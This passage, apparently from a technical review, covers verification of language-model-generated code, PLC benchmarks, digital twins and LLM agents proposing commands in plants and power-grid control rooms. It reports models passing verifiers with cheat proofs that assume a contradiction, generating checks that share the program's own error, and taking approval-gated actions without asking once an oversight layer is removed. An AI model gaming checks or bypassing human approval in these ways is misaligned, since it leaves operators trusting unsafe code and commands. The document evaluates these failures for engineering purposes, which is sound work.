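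Older scores on verified code can be misleading. DafnyBench tests whether a model can restore hints removed from programs in Dafny, a language with built-in contracts. The verifier needs these hints to complete its proofs. The best score in the original study was about 68%, but a model reached about 89% in a later test, according to *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026).

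Restoring hints is a narrow task, because the program and its contract already exist. Models do much worse when they have to write more themselves. *AlgoVeri* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave models the contracts for 77 textbook algorithms and asked for code and proofs in three verification systems. CLEVER, a benchmark discussed in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026), uses Lean, a language that requires more explicit proofs.

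| Benchmark | What the model writes | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| VeriContest, in Rust | Contract | 57.2% |
| VeriContest, in Rust | Proof | 13.8% |
| VeriContest, in Rust | Contract, code and proof | 6.8% |
| AlgoVeri, in Dafny | Code and proof | 42.9% |
| AlgoVeri, in Rust | Code and proof | 24.7% |
| AlgoVeri, in Lean | Code and proof | 11.7% |
| CLEVER, in Lean | Proof of correctness | 54.0% with a specialised prover, at most 23.6% with general models |

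The AlgoVeri figures are based on one series of repairs per problem. None of these tests includes the strongest models of autumn 2026, which will probably do better.

A high acceptance rate can also be weak evidence of correctness. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, reran an earlier pipeline with Claude Opus 4.7 on short programming tasks. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs, but only 5.3% of the accepted programs had any postcondition. For the rest, Dafny checked properties such as termination, but not whether the program's answers were right.

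In the researchers' own pipeline, every accepted program has a postcondition that refers to a separate specification. Even so, 11 to 15% of these programs failed tests the model had not seen. One possible reason is that some postconditions are too weak. If a program should return the largest number in a list, its postcondition might require only that the result not be negative. A program that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 would satisfy that postcondition.

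Xie and colleagues found such gaps in their own benchmark by testing the postconditions against deliberately wrong outputs. Sixty postconditions accepted at least one wrong output, even though experts had already reviewed them.

A generated proof can also contain a cheat that makes the verifier accept it. In AlgoVeri, some proofs passed only because they had the verifier assume a contradiction, from which any statement follows. Dafny accepted 55.8% of the solutions from Google's Gemini 3 Flash, but the share fell to 40.3% after a second language model filtered out solutions that contained cheats or used the wrong algorithm.

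### FORGE: ordinary code with three verifiers

Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) don't ask the language model for proofs at all. In their pipeline, FORGE, the model writes Java, a language it knows well from training. Conventional programs then derive the material for the proofs from the Java code:

1. Engineers write numbered requirements.
2. Claude Opus 4.8 writes the Java in stages, from the overall structure down to the control logic, and records which requirement each part implements.
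3. Ordinary programs compile the code, look for requirements without code and code without requirements, and check that the Java follows FORGE's restrictions.
4. Transformation programs turn the Java into a state machine, which shows the controller's modes and what makes it switch between them. From the Java and the state machine, they generate input for three verifiers.
5. The three verifiers check this input, and a separate program looks for proofs that had nothing to prove.
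6. FORGE turns each failure into a correction prompt that points to the relevant lines of Java. The model edits the code, and the process repeats until every check passes or the run reaches its limit.

The three verifiers look for different faults. Dafny checks each transition between modes against its contract. FDR4 explores how the whole state machine can behave. Isabelle, a theorem prover, works with logical descriptions of the modes and transitions.

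| Fault | Found by | Typical correction |
|---|---|---|
| A transition breaks its contract, for example by ending in the wrong mode | Dafny | Make the transition depend on a specific event |
| The controller gets stuck in a mode where it responds to no event | FDR4 | Add a way out of the mode |
| The controller cycles endlessly through internal steps | FDR4 | Make one of the steps wait for an outside event |
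| No operation covers one of the modes | Isabelle | Add an idle step |
| An update breaks a condition that must always hold | Isabelle | Change the update |
| There was nothing to prove | Separate audit | Generate a meaningful statement to prove |

Wei and colleagues tested FORGE on three published designs for robots and vehicles:

| | SRanger | Last Response Engine | Chemical Detector |
|---|---|---|---|
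| Purpose | Drives and turns away from obstacles | Keeps an underwater vehicle safe | Searches for the source of a gas leak |
| Requirements | 23 | 51 | 81 |
| Lines of Java | 221 | 613 | 618 |
| Verified in a single attempt | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Verified with all feedback | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Attempts needed with feedback | 2 | 2 to 3 | 2 to 3 |
| Verified without feedback from the verifiers | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

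All 15 runs with feedback ended in code that passed every check, while none of the 30 single attempts without feedback did. That contrast overstates how bad the first drafts were. All ten single attempts at the Chemical Detector failed to compile, so an ordinary compiler would have caught them. All ten at SRanger compiled but contained a clash between a clock's name and a reserved word. Renaming the clock fixes this without changing what the robot does.

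The last row of the table is better evidence for the verifiers. In these 15 runs, Claude received the compiler's errors and similar feedback, but no results from the verifiers. Each run stopped once the code compiled and the transformations worked. Every program then failed at least one verifier. In six runs only Dafny found a fault, and in two only Isabelle did. FDR4 never found a fault in a program that Dafny and Isabelle both accepted.

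A failed proof doesn't always mean the program is dangerous, though. The Chemical Detector has a final mode in which it does nothing, and only Isabelle reported this as a fault. Wei and colleagues describe the Java program's behaviour as harmless. The model added an idle step, and the proof succeeded.

### Which mistakes could still get through?

FORGE generates the Dafny contracts from the Java code. If a requirement sets a threshold of 1.5 seconds and the model writes 0.5, the contract will probably contain 0.5 too, and the proof can still succeed. FORGE does check that each requirement has some code, but Wei and colleagues acknowledge that this finds missing implementations, not incorrect ones.

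The results also depend on a lot of human preparation. The researchers wrote the requirements themselves, and those for the underwater vehicle already specify variables, modes and the conditions for changing mode. The language model therefore had much less to design than it would from an ordinary customer's specification.

The Java code has to follow a strict pattern so that the transformation programs can recognise the state machine. For example, the main decision logic has to be a two-level series of if-else statements, and several common features of modern Java are forbidden. Engineers of safety-critical software are used to such restrictions, but existing code will rarely meet them.

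Engineers also have to trust the transformation programs. The one that extracts the state machine has about 4,400 lines, and nobody has proved that the state machine always behaves like the Java code. If the program left out a transition, FDR4 and Isabelle would check a state machine that differs from the running code. Wei and colleagues therefore offer the results as evidence for an engineer to review. The tools would also need qualification before anyone could rely on them for certification.

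None of the three proofs covers timing on real hardware. FDR4 can represent time as a series of abstract steps, but it doesn't measure how long the Java code takes to run on a particular processor. A correct braking command can still arrive too late if the program pauses to free unused memory.

All the tests used Claude and controllers of a similar kind, so they don't show how well FORGE would work with another model or a more complicated system.

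### C code in trucks

Engineers can also write contracts like `brake`'s for C code in real vehicles. Amilon, Sevenhuijsen and colleagues (2026), in *Contract Based Verification of Non-functional Requirements for Embedded Automotive C Code*, tried this on two safety-critical modules from Scania trucks. Two of the authors work for Scania's parent company.

The truck modules have a simple structure. Every 10 milliseconds, a scheduler calls a function that reads values from a shared database, calculates a result and writes it back. The code has no recursion or unbounded loops. Proofs may therefore be easier than in VeriContest, where some programs need dozens of loop invariants, and the low benchmark scores may underestimate the success rate for this kind of code.

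Amilon and colleagues found that a contract for a function's result does not catch every fault in generated code. A function can return the right value but still call a function in another module that it should never use, or read a variable before the program has given it a meaningful value. To catch such faults, they wrote 17 rules that go beyond MISRA. The rules cover which functions a module may call, in what order, and how data may pass between modules. Generated code had broken rules of this kind in earlier work. Their checker covers some of the 17 rules and runs alongside Frama-C and a MISRA check.

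In preliminary experiments, two language models wrote versions of two industrial code modules that passed all the checks. This is encouraging, but two modules is a small sample, and people wrote the contracts. An older tool described in *CASP* (2025) produced verified C for most of its benchmark problems by sending compiler and verifier errors back to the model. SPARK, a provable subset of Ada, has similar contracts, but there is much less evidence on generated SPARK code.

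### Programs for industrial plant

Programmable logic controllers (PLCs) control conveyors, grippers and other industrial equipment. A PLC repeats a short cycle in which it reads the sensors, runs its program and sets the outputs. The program has to allow for the time the equipment takes to respond.

*PLCWorld* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) connects generated PLC programs to a simulated plant. It uses 100 tasks under various conditions, for a total of 473 cases. In one example, a program signals a gripper to close, waits a fixed time and then raises the lift. If the gripper is slow, the lift goes up without the workpiece.

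GPT-5.5 completed 84% of the easy cases but only 24.5% of the hard ones, where independent jobs share equipment. Of the hard motion-control cases that ran, 65% broke a safety constraint, for example by making a prohibited movement.

Kim and colleagues also adapted four published workflows that add compilers, verifiers or other checks to GPT-5.5, but none was consistently better than GPT-5.5 alone. With one workflow, LLM4PLC, 99 of the 100 programs compiled, yet 44% of their cases ended in failure or a safety violation. LLM4PLC's formal verification checks a model of the plan that the language model wrote, rather than the final program.

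Another workflow, Agents4PLC, translates the program itself for the verifier. It verified 11 of the 100 programs and ran out of time on 69. The 11 verified programs completed 37 of their 40 cases without an observed safety violation, while the 69 that timed out completed 148 of 354. The verified programs may have had easier tasks, though, so the difference doesn't measure the benefit of verification.

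One program generated by Agents4PLC passed its checks but still got stuck. It had to hand a workpiece to a receiver and waited for confirmation of receipt before letting go, but the receiver could only confirm receipt after the release. The checks missed this because Agents4PLC had also generated the properties to check, and they contained the same misunderstanding as the program.

Nobody has compared the simulator with measurements from real equipment. Proofs about PLCs depend on how each tool interprets the program. *A Benchmark Suite and Ground-Truth Methodology for Formal Verification of IEC 61131-3* (Dantas, 2026) collects 50 PLC programs with known correct answers for testing verifiers. The verifiers differed on the meaning of a standard timer. A proof that a motor stops after two seconds may therefore hold in the verifier but not on the controller in the plant.

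*Spec2Control* (2025) reports much better figures for a tool that turns written descriptions of plant control into diagrams of ready-made function blocks. The tool was more than 97% correct and saved about 95% of the effort. The correctness figure measures agreement with a baseline, and according to Kim and colleagues, the study reports no results from running the programs. The tool also did not yet handle sequences of steps, such as closing a gripper before raising a lift.

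### A correct proof of an unsafe brake

The contract for `brake` has a fault that a verifier can't find, because neither the contract nor the code takes the car's speed into account. Suppose that the brakes take 0.2 seconds to respond and then slow the car at a constant rate a, with a stationary obstacle ahead. A car travelling at speed v needs this distance to stop:

s = 0.2v + v² / (2a)

With illustrative values of 8 m/s² for a on a dry road and 4 m/s² on a wet one, the distances are:

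| Speed | Dry road | Wet road |
|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 6 m | 10 m |
| 50 km/h | 15 m | 27 m |
| 100 km/h | 54 m | 102 m |

The function always brakes when an obstacle is 20 metres away, as its contract requires. On a dry road, this prevents a crash at speeds up to about 59 km/h. A car travelling at 100 km/h still hits the obstacle at about 84 km/h. In a traffic jam, the function keeps the brakes on as long as the car ahead is less than 20 metres away.

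A language model that writes both the contract and the code can easily put the same 20 metres in both, just as Agents4PLC repeated its error about the receiver. Testing the contract against wrong outputs, as Xie and colleagues did, could expose the fault. For example, the contract accepts "don't brake" for a car 40 metres from an obstacle. An engineer who imagines the car at 100 km/h will see that this is wrong, but someone has to think of including the speed.

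The rule of braking at 1.5 seconds to collision takes speed into account and, under the same assumptions, prevents a crash on a dry road at speeds up to about 75 km/h. Engineers could also add the speed as an input and replace the 20 metres with s. A proof would then show that the software commands braking early enough at any speed, provided the values in the formula are right.

With *a* set to 8 m/s², a car at 100 km/h starts to brake 54 metres from the obstacle. On the wet road it needs 102 metres, so it crashes even though the code still meets the improved contract. The proof shows that the code matches the formula. The car's safety now depends on the numbers and assumptions in the specification, including the response time of the brakes, the grip of the tyres and the accuracy of the measured distance. Engineers have to check these on a road, or in a simulation they have good reason to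 trust.

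## What can simulation and digital twins verify?

A simulation can show that a car braking 54 metres from an obstacle stops in time on a dry road but crashes on a wet one. To show the crash, it must include a wet road with the right grip. Engineers use three main simulation set-ups, which differ in how much of the real system they include.

In an offline simulation, the car, the road and the sensors are all software. Engineers can run thousands of drives overnight, repeat any of them exactly, and include situations too dangerous to test on a road. But if the simulated brakes slow the car at 8 m/s², the test does not cover a car whose worn brakes slow it at only 6 m/s².

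A digital twin of that car can cover it, because a twin includes a way to adjust the model to the car's own data, as *Reusing Model Validation Methods for the Continuous Validation of Digital Twins* (2025) points out. If measurements show that the car slows at 6 m/s², the twin gets the new value, and its predicted stopping distance from 100 km/h rises from 54 to 70 metres.

In hardware-in-the-loop testing, engineers put the real controller on a bench and connect it to a computer that simulates the rest of the car. In real time, the computer sends the signals that a radar would send, reads the brake command and updates the simulated car's motion. Engineers can measure how long the code takes to run on its actual processor, which the proofs in FORGE did not cover. They can also unplug the radar cable to see whether the controller warns the driver or keeps using the last distance it received.

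| Set-up | What is real | What it can show | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline simulation | At most the control software | How a design behaves in many situations | Whether the simulated car and road match real ones |
| Digital twin | One physical system, which supplies data | How this system will probably react in its present state | How it reacts in conditions that the data don't cover |
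| Hardware-in-the-loop | The controller, sometimes with sensors or brakes | Timing, connections and reactions to faults | Whether the simulated surroundings are accurate |

A simulated success is weaker evidence than a simulated crash, because it depends on how accurate the simulation is and which situations engineers choose to simulate. A crash gives them something to investigate even if the simulation is rough.

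### From the engineering model to the twin

Much of the information for a twin already exists in the system model. A program could turn each part in the SysML v2 braking model into a component of the twin and each port into a data feed. For example, `radar.dataOut` would become a stream of distances and closing speeds from the real car. The program could not derive how the car moves, because the model contains no mass, tyre grip or equations of motion. Engineers have to add these and fit the values to measurements.

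The EU project MATISSE, which started in September 2024, develops methods for building twins from engineering models. CORDIS's *Model-based engineering of Digital Twins for early verification and validation*, the project's report on its first year, lists four aims:

- a method that starts from the requirements for a twin;
- an architecture with trace links from the needs of each use case to the finished twin;
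- services for automated testing, monitoring and prediction;
- demonstrators that measure gains in efficiency and reliability in real industrial cases.

By August 2025, the partners had collected industrial requirements, designed an initial architecture, reviewed the literature, produced a first version of the conceptual framework and published 39 papers. Work on test generation had begun only in the tenth month, and the demonstrators in transport, manufacturing and energy were still to come. The report gives no measurements of faults found or effort saved.

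The publications on Mälardalen University's *MATISSE* page include the vision paper by Bucaioni and colleagues and a paper on generating Asset Administration Shells from SysML v2 models. An Asset Administration Shell is a standard, machine-readable description of an industrial component, including its properties, units and functions.

*LieberLieber builds digital twin for Siemens microgrid* (Rogerson, 2025) describes plans for a digital twin of a microgrid on the Siemens campus in Vienna, a small local power network with charging stations for electric cars. Such networks usually follow fixed rules. Siemens and its partners instead want a twin that receives live data, adapts the rules to weather forecasts and the season, and eventually controls energy management by itself. They plan to use inductive logic programming, a technique that derives general rules from examples. Siemens also expects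 continuous checks of the twin's accuracy. The article reports no results from the microgrid.

### Test scenarios from language models

Engineers can use generative AI to write test scenarios or parts of the twin. They can also let it propose commands, then test those commands on the twin before sending them to the plant.

*Teach-to-Crash* (Ghazal, Gaaloul and Maxim, 2026) uses two language models to find traffic situations that lead to collisions in CARLA, the driving simulator that Pan and colleagues used for emergency braking. It divides the area around the tested car into a grid, and each scenario gives every other vehicle a sequence of grid positions and speeds. For example, a vehicle could start at the front left at 32 mph and then move directly in front of the car.

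A weaker model, the "student", writes ten scenarios at a time. An ordinary program checks their format, and CARLA runs them. When the collision rate and the time until a crash stop improving, a stronger "teacher" model gives the student new instructions, such as making one vehicle cut in more sharply while another blocks the car's escape route.

The comparison included PAFOT, which searches the same kind of grid with a genetic algorithm, and ChatScene, in which a language model writes scenarios without feedback from the simulator.

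| Average result | Teach-to-Crash | PAFOT | ChatScene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenarios that end in a collision | 90.8% | 79.1% | 64.0% |
| Time until the collision | 18.3 s | 23.7 s | 30.3 s |
| Collisions per simulated hour | 136 | 179 | under 46 |

Teach-to-Crash found about 404 distinct groups of failures in each run of at most 450 scenarios, so it did not just repeat the same crash.

The 90.8% is not an estimate of how often the car would crash in traffic, because the other vehicles were trying to cause a collision. Some of the crashes may also have been impossible to avoid. The researchers count a collision as avoidable if, at some point in the last two seconds, the car had at least 5 metres of room to the side or more clear distance ahead than this:

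d = v² / (2 × 6.5 m/s²) + 1.5 m

At 50 km/h, d is about 16 metres. By this measure, 60% of the collisions were avoidable on average, with 40% avoidable under one speed policy for the tested car and 80% under the other. Ghazal and colleagues chose the thresholds themselves and call the measure weak evidence that a scenario exposes a fault engineers can correct. The formula also leaves out the time the brakes need to respond.

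It is harder to say how much of the possible traffic the 404 groups cover. *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records* (2026) points out that the field has no agreed definition of coverage. Even two vehicles taking two steps each, with eight possible positions and seven speed bands at each step, allow almost 10 million combinations. Those combinations include no pedestrians, rain or radar failures, and all the tests used one highway-like map. Within those limits, the study is good evidence that language models can find varied crashes quickly, but passing every scenario would not show that a car brakes for pedestrians.

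Engineers can also start from a known crash and test whether the fault returns in slightly different situations after a software update. In *Bug2Scenario* (2026), a language model suggests changes to the weather, routes or other vehicles, and fixed rules turn these into scenarios meant to keep the original cause of the crash. By a strict measure, the method kept that cause 6.7 percentage points more often than the comparison method, a difference that could be due to chance. When borderline cases were also counted, the difference was 10.6 points and statistically significant.

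### Parts of the twin from datasheets

*Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (Xia, 2026), a University of Stuttgart dissertation, tested whether language models can write the descriptions that a digital twin needs. The models generated entries for Asset Administration Shells from the documentation of 20 industrial components. Seven people reviewed 2,259 entries and found 62% to 79% usable without changes, depending on the model and set-up.

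An entry counted as usable only if its name, definition, unit and other fields were all correct. Most kinds of field were more than 95% accurate, but if five fields are each correct 95% of the time and their errors are independent, all five are correct only 77% of the time.

This could save engineers much of the typing, but they would still have to check every entry, because they wouldn't know in advance which ones were wrong. A pressure limit of 10 bar entered as 10 psi would be too low by a factor of about 14. The test also didn't cover the equations that a twin needs to predict how a plant will behave.

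### Commands from language models

A twin is especially useful when an agent proposes commands during operation. *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2025) describes a loop in which one agent monitors the plant, another proposes a command, a twin simulates the command, and a validation agent compares the outcome with the limits. If the command fails, a further agent revises the prompt and the loop starts again. After a set number of failures, a cautious fallback program or a human operator takes over.

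They tested two parts of this idea separately. In the first test, GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini had to find a route from a faulty state to normal operation in randomly generated diagrams of states and permitted transitions. Both found a valid route every time within five corrections. A small Llama model succeeded only 30% of the time on the largest diagrams. The diagrams did not come from a plant, and a conventional search algorithm would always find the shortest route.

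In the second test, a language model controlled two heaters on a small laboratory kit to hold their average temperature steady while a fan cooled one of them. Vyas and Mercangöz compared the model with a PID controller, a standard formula that reacts to the current error, its accumulation over time and its rate of change. The average error on the real heaters was 1.03 with GPT-3.5 and 0.76 with PID, and on the digital twin it was 0.62 with GPT-3.5 and 0.21 with PID. PID was clearly better in both cases, although Vyas and Mercangöz describe the performance as similar.

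The PID controller's error was more than three times as large on the real heaters as on the twin, so an engineer who had tested only on the twin would have expected much better control. Part of the difference came from room conditions and starting temperatures that varied between real runs.

The test also shows why a language model should not replace the simulation. In one prediction, the simulated temperature rose by about half a degree between seconds 3 and 30, while the language model predicted a rise of almost four degrees. In some calculations, the language model left out the heat lost to the room. It was also slow, taking 34 seconds on average for each decision on the real heaters and 73 seconds at worst.

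Xia used a real production line in a university laboratory, with modules for transport, production, testing and storage. Users described a task in ordinary language, and agents based on text-davinci-003, an old OpenAI model, planned the steps. The line completed 88% of 50 tasks. The digital twin mainly translated between the agents and the machines, and the agents did not use it to simulate plans before executing them.

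In a second study, a language model had to choose the next command in each of 100 recorded situations. GPT-4o matched the reference command in 81% of them. It got all the routine cases right, but only 41% of the exceptions, such as missing parts and sensor failures. In one example, a conveyor failed to move and the correct response was to alert a supervisor, but a model ran the conveyor in reverse to clear a possible jam.

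After training on examples from the same production line, GPT-4o chose the right command in all 100 cases. A Mistral model improved overall, but its score on exceptions fell from 19% to 9%. Xia warns that such training changes how a model responds to every input, so engineers should use it only if they know well enough which situations will occur. People supervised the line throughout, and Xia recommends keeping them in charge.

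Neither study measured whether trying commands on a twin helps. Vyas and Mercangöz (2026), in *OperAItor*, compare five arrangements in a simulated chemical plant with a reactor and a distillation column:

- no check beyond whether the plant's control system can execute the command;
- a review by a second call to the same language model;
- a 30-minute trial on a twin;
- fixed rules about the evidence, authority and procedures for the command;
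- the same rules followed by a 30-minute trial.

The researchers tested 20 situations with one or more faults. If a pump fails, for instance, the agent can start the spare. Without an agent, the plant had to stop in 18 situations. With GPT-5 nano, Qwen3 8B or Mistral 7B and a check on the commands, it stopped in 5 to 8. In four situations with failed condenser cooling, no single command they tried could have saved production.

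The type of check mattered for the smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B. In 20 situations, the plant stopped 13 times without a check, 7 times with fixed rules and 15 times when the language model reviewed its own proposals. The increase from 13 to 15 could be chance, but the review didn't help.

| Study | Task | Result | Real equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vyas and Mercangöz, 2025 | Find a route to normal operation | 100% with GPT-4o, after up to five corrections | None |
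| Vyas and Mercangöz, 2025 | Control two heaters | Less accurate than PID | Small laboratory kit |
| Xia | Plan production tasks | 88% of 50 tasks | Laboratory production line |
| Xia | Choose the next command | 81% of 100 cases with GPT-4o, 100% after training | Cases based on the same line |
| Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026 | Keep a faulty plant running | 5 to 8 stops instead of 18 with three of four models | None |

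None of these studies involved a full-scale industrial plant. Most of the language models they used are old or small. Current models would probably choose better commands, but they would not make the twin's predictions more accurate.

### When is a prediction good enough?

Suppose that a reactor must not get hotter than 95 degrees. An agent proposes a command, and the twin predicts a peak of 91 degrees. Whether the command is acceptable depends on how far the real peak could exceed the predicted one. If ŷ is the predicted peak, ε the twin's error bound and L the limit, the rule is:

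accept only if ŷ + ε ≤ L

The command passes with an error bound of 3 degrees, because the peak could reach at most 94 degrees, but it fails with a bound of 5 degrees, because the peak could then reach 96.

To estimate the bound, engineers compare earlier predictions with what happened in the plant. For each command, they calculate:

e = measured peak − predicted peak

A positive value means the plant got hotter than the twin predicted. The comparison has to use the peak, because a twin with a small average error can still miss a short spike.

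The more comparisons engineers make, the more confident they can be in the bound. If they make 59 comparisons and use the largest error as the bound, they can be 95% confident that no more than 5% of future errors will exceed it, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. By the same arithmetic as for test driving, they would need about 30,000 comparisons to show with the same confidence that no more than one error in 10,000 exceeds the bound. Few plants can provide that many, so engineers may have to add a margin based on physical calculations, such as how much hotter the reactor would get if the cooling were 10% weaker.

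A single error bound may not suit every situation. *Modeling and Simulation Based Engineering in the Context of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) gives the example of a spacecraft twin with separate error thresholds for heat, power and orbit. The twin may tolerate larger deviations while the spacecraft enters or leaves the Earth's shadow. In the reactor rule, a larger tolerance means a larger ε, which leaves less room for commands. Predictions further into the future usually need a larger ε too.

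Even a carefully measured bound on a twin's error can fail outside the range in which engineers tested the twin. Suppose the heat released by a reaction doubles every 10 degrees, from 10 kilowatts at 70 degrees to 20 at 80 and 40 at 90. A simple twin draws a straight line through the values at 70 and 80 degrees. Between these temperatures, it overestimates the heat by at most about 0.9 kilowatts. At 90 degrees, it predicts 30 kilowatts instead of 40. This error is more than ten times as large, and it is dangerous because the twin now underestimates the heat. More comparisons between 70 and 80 degrees would not reveal it.

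The rule therefore needs a second condition, that the plant's state, the command and the predicted course all lie within the tested range. This condition is hardest to meet during rare faults, because engineers have few measurements of them for testing the twin. Vyas and Mercangöz want agents to help with these faults because operators have little experience of them.

The OperAItor study avoids this problem because its twin is an exact copy of the simulated plant, including any active faults, so its error bound is effectively zero. The simulated plant is also paused while the language model works. The results show what can be achieved with a perfect twin and unlimited time, and they would probably be worse on a real plant.

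One of the study's checks does leave some room below the limit. It measures the remaining margin m for a value s with an upper limit L and a normal value s₀:

m = (L − s) / (L − s₀)

The margin is 1 in normal operation and 0 at the limit. A command fails if it takes the plant past a limit, or if it makes the smallest margin more than 0.2 lower than it would be without the command. The column's pressure is normally 1.0 bar, and the plant shuts down at 1.35 bar. If the pressure would peak at 1.10 bar without the command and 1.20 bar with it, the smallest margin is 0.43 instead of 0.71, so the command fails even though the pressure stays below the limit. The 0.2 threshold is a fixed choice and isn't based on a measured error in the twin.

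Refusing a command can be less safe than applying it. Suppose the reactor would reach 97 degrees without intervention, and the proposed command would keep it below 96 even in the worst case. The rule rejects the command because 96 is over the limit, even though the reactor would get hotter without it. With the plain twin trial in OperAItor, the system can therefore apply the best available command if it improves on doing nothing, then decide again after 10 minutes. The plant's conventional shutdown system remains active in the meantime.

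The bound can also become outdated as pipes clog and sensors drift. *Verification of Digital Twins using Classical and Statistical Model Checking* (2025) warns that checking a twin during design does not ensure that it works correctly later. *OpenTwin* (2026), which concerns twins of mobile phone networks, proves limits on how often a monitor raises false alarms and how long it can miss a real change, but only under stated assumptions about the data. Such monitoring still seems uncommon. *Reusing Model Validation Methods* quotes a survey that found hardly any publications on checking twins against their real counterparts during operation.

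### When the controller and the twin share a mistake

Suppose a language model writes both the reactor's controller and its twin, and assumes in both that the cooling pump delivers its full flow. The real pump delivers only 80%. The controller proposes a command that needs full cooling, the twin predicts a peak of 91 degrees, and the command passes. The real reactor might reach 98 degrees. Repeating the simulation wouldn't reveal the error, because every run would use the same wrong flow.

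The same thing can happen without a language model if engineers derive the controller and the twin from one SysML v2 model. If the SysML model wrongly makes the radar responsible for reporting its own failure, the controller and the twin may both contain the error. The twin can then show that the controller matches the SysML model, but not that the model is right. The Siemens plan needs particular care because it uses the twin both to control the microgrid and to verify its operation.

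One remedy is to correct the twin only with measurements from the real system. *Darpan* (2026), a framework for twins of computing infrastructure, does this by keeping the results of trial simulations separate, so the twin's own predictions can't end up in the data used to adjust it. In the reactor, measured temperatures would soon show that cooling was weaker than predicted, but only if someone had run the plant under conditions where the difference mattered.

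Engineers can also build the twin from different information. *Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (2026) proposes a twin that checks every change to a data centre before it takes effect. The program that suggests the changes uses a simplified model, while the twin also covers heat and brief power spikes. For the reactor, a separate team could write the twin from physical equations and the pump's test records, without seeing the controller. As with two AI systems in a car, nobody should assume that the twin's errors are independent of the controller's. But engineers can compare the twin's predictions directly with the plant's behaviour, so they don't have to rely on independence alone.

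None of the three agent studies deliberately put the same mistake into the controller and the twin to see how many dangerous commands would pass. Such a test would be easy to add to a simulated plant like OperAItor's. In a real plant, engineers can start by listing the assumptions the controller and the twin share and checking the most important ones against measurements. For the cooling pump, a flow meter would be enough.

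## How can a language model help run a plant or vehicle safely?

A digital twin can catch some bad commands, but the protection a plant needs depends first on what its engineers let the language model do. The table lists five uses in order of how much authority the model has, with a water tank that has a pump and a drain as the example.

| Use | Example | What a wrong output can do | Main protection |
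|---|---|---|---|
| Explain data | "The level rose by half a metre last night" | Mislead the operator | Conventional software supplies the numbers |
| Advise | "Consider opening the drain" | Lead the operator to a bad decision | The operator's own knowledge and instruments |
| Request an action | Prepare a command to open the drain | Harm the plant if the operator approves it by mistake | Approval of that exact command |
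| Set a target | "Keep the level at 6 m" | Keep the plant in a poor state | A conventional controller and a permitted range |
| Command actuators | Run the pump directly | Take effect at once | A safety filter or fallback controller |

The same mistake gets more dangerous further down the table. If the model confuses two tanks in an explanation, the operator may notice the wrong label, but if it confuses them while running the pumps, it fills the wrong tank.

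### An assistant for grid control rooms

Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos (2026), in *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin*, built an assistant for the people who run electricity transmission grids. It explains data and requests actions. An operator could ask for yesterday's highest load, for example, and the system would answer in five steps:

1. The language model chooses one of nine permitted tools and fills in details such as the data series and the date.
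2. An ordinary program, the governance layer, checks that the tool is on the list, that the details are valid and that the model has not used up its limit of five steps.
3. Conventional software fetches the measurements. For other questions, it calculates the flow of power through the grid.
4. The layer reduces the result to numbered facts. F1 might be the highest load, with its unit and time.
5. The model writes the answer with "F1" where the number belongs, and the layer inserts the value. If the model writes a number of its own, the layer withholds the text and shows a standard summary.

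Three of the tools also need the operator's approval. For these, the layer issues a token that works once, expires after five minutes and covers only the proposed tool and details. The operator confirms with a button, so nothing typed into the chat counts as approval.

One of the three tools simulates the failure of power lines, and the other two start forecasts. None of them switches anything in the grid. The system is a prototype that runs on a simplified model of the Greek grid with 46 lines.

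The researchers wrote 118 tasks, including questions with missing data and attempts to trick the model. They ran each task five times with Mistral-Nemo, a small model with 12 billion parameters. It chose the right tool in 96.5% of the runs that tested tool choice and completed 93.7% of all 590 runs. In every run, the system used only permitted tools, kept to the step limit, waited for approval where necessary and took its numbers from the data. These four rules also held in 1,416 runs with four different models. The layer's checks took 12 to 16 milliseconds per request, while a whole answer took about two seconds.

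With the layer removed, Mistral-Nemo executed all 45 requests that needed approval without asking anyone, as expected, because the approval step is part of the layer. The model still chose the right tool about as often as with the layer, but the data supported the numbers in only 39% of its answers.

Mylonas and colleagues calculate with 95% confidence that the rules hold in at least 99.8% of runs. They add that this describes their benchmark, since repeated runs of related tasks are not independent. The failures say more about what could go wrong in a control room:

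| What went wrong | Runs |
|---|---|
| Wrong data source, date, hour or number of records | 11 |
| Answer listed the tables searched, not the tables found | 7 |
| Refusal or irrelevant answer during an attack | 5 |
| Request for approval named one power line instead of two | 3 |
| Data reported as missing without a search | 3 |
| Reply in an unusable format | 3 |

In one of the 11 runs in the first row, the model answered a question about wind power with figures for solar power. The figures were real and had the right unit, so the answer didn't break any rules. The answer named its source, so an attentive operator could have noticed the mistake. Similarly, an operator who approves a simulation with one failed line instead of two may get a reassuring result for the wrong situation.

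Nobody knows yet how often operators would notice, because the researchers used a test program in place of the operator to approve the requests. They have not yet run their planned study with people.

They also replaced the language model with a simple program that chooses tools by fixed rules. On routine questions that need only one tool, it succeeded in 144 of 150 runs (96%), slightly more than Mistral-Nemo's 94% in the main test. It failed every task that needs two tools because it can choose only one. The test questions come from templates, and real operators word theirs less predictably. A language model should have a bigger advantage with less predictable wording, but the benchmark doesn't measure that.

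### A slow supervisor above a fast controller

When a model sets targets, nobody approves each one. Du and Chan (2026), in *Large Language Models in the Loop*, a survey of language models in control systems, recommend that the model act as a slow supervisor. Every few seconds or minutes it chooses settings such as a target, a limit or an operating mode. A conventional controller calculates the actual commands, often many times a second:

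u(t) = κ(x(t); θ)

Here u is the command, x the plant's current state, κ the controller's formula and θ its settings, which stay the same until the model supplies new ones. In a car, the model might recognise heavy rain and lower the target speed from 100 to 80 km/h, while the cruise control keeps operating the accelerator and brakes. *VLM-MPC*, one of the driving systems reviewed in *VLM-CASE* (2026), works roughly like this. Its vision-language model, which processes images as well as text, sets the speed, the gap to the car ahead and the priorities for a conventional controller.

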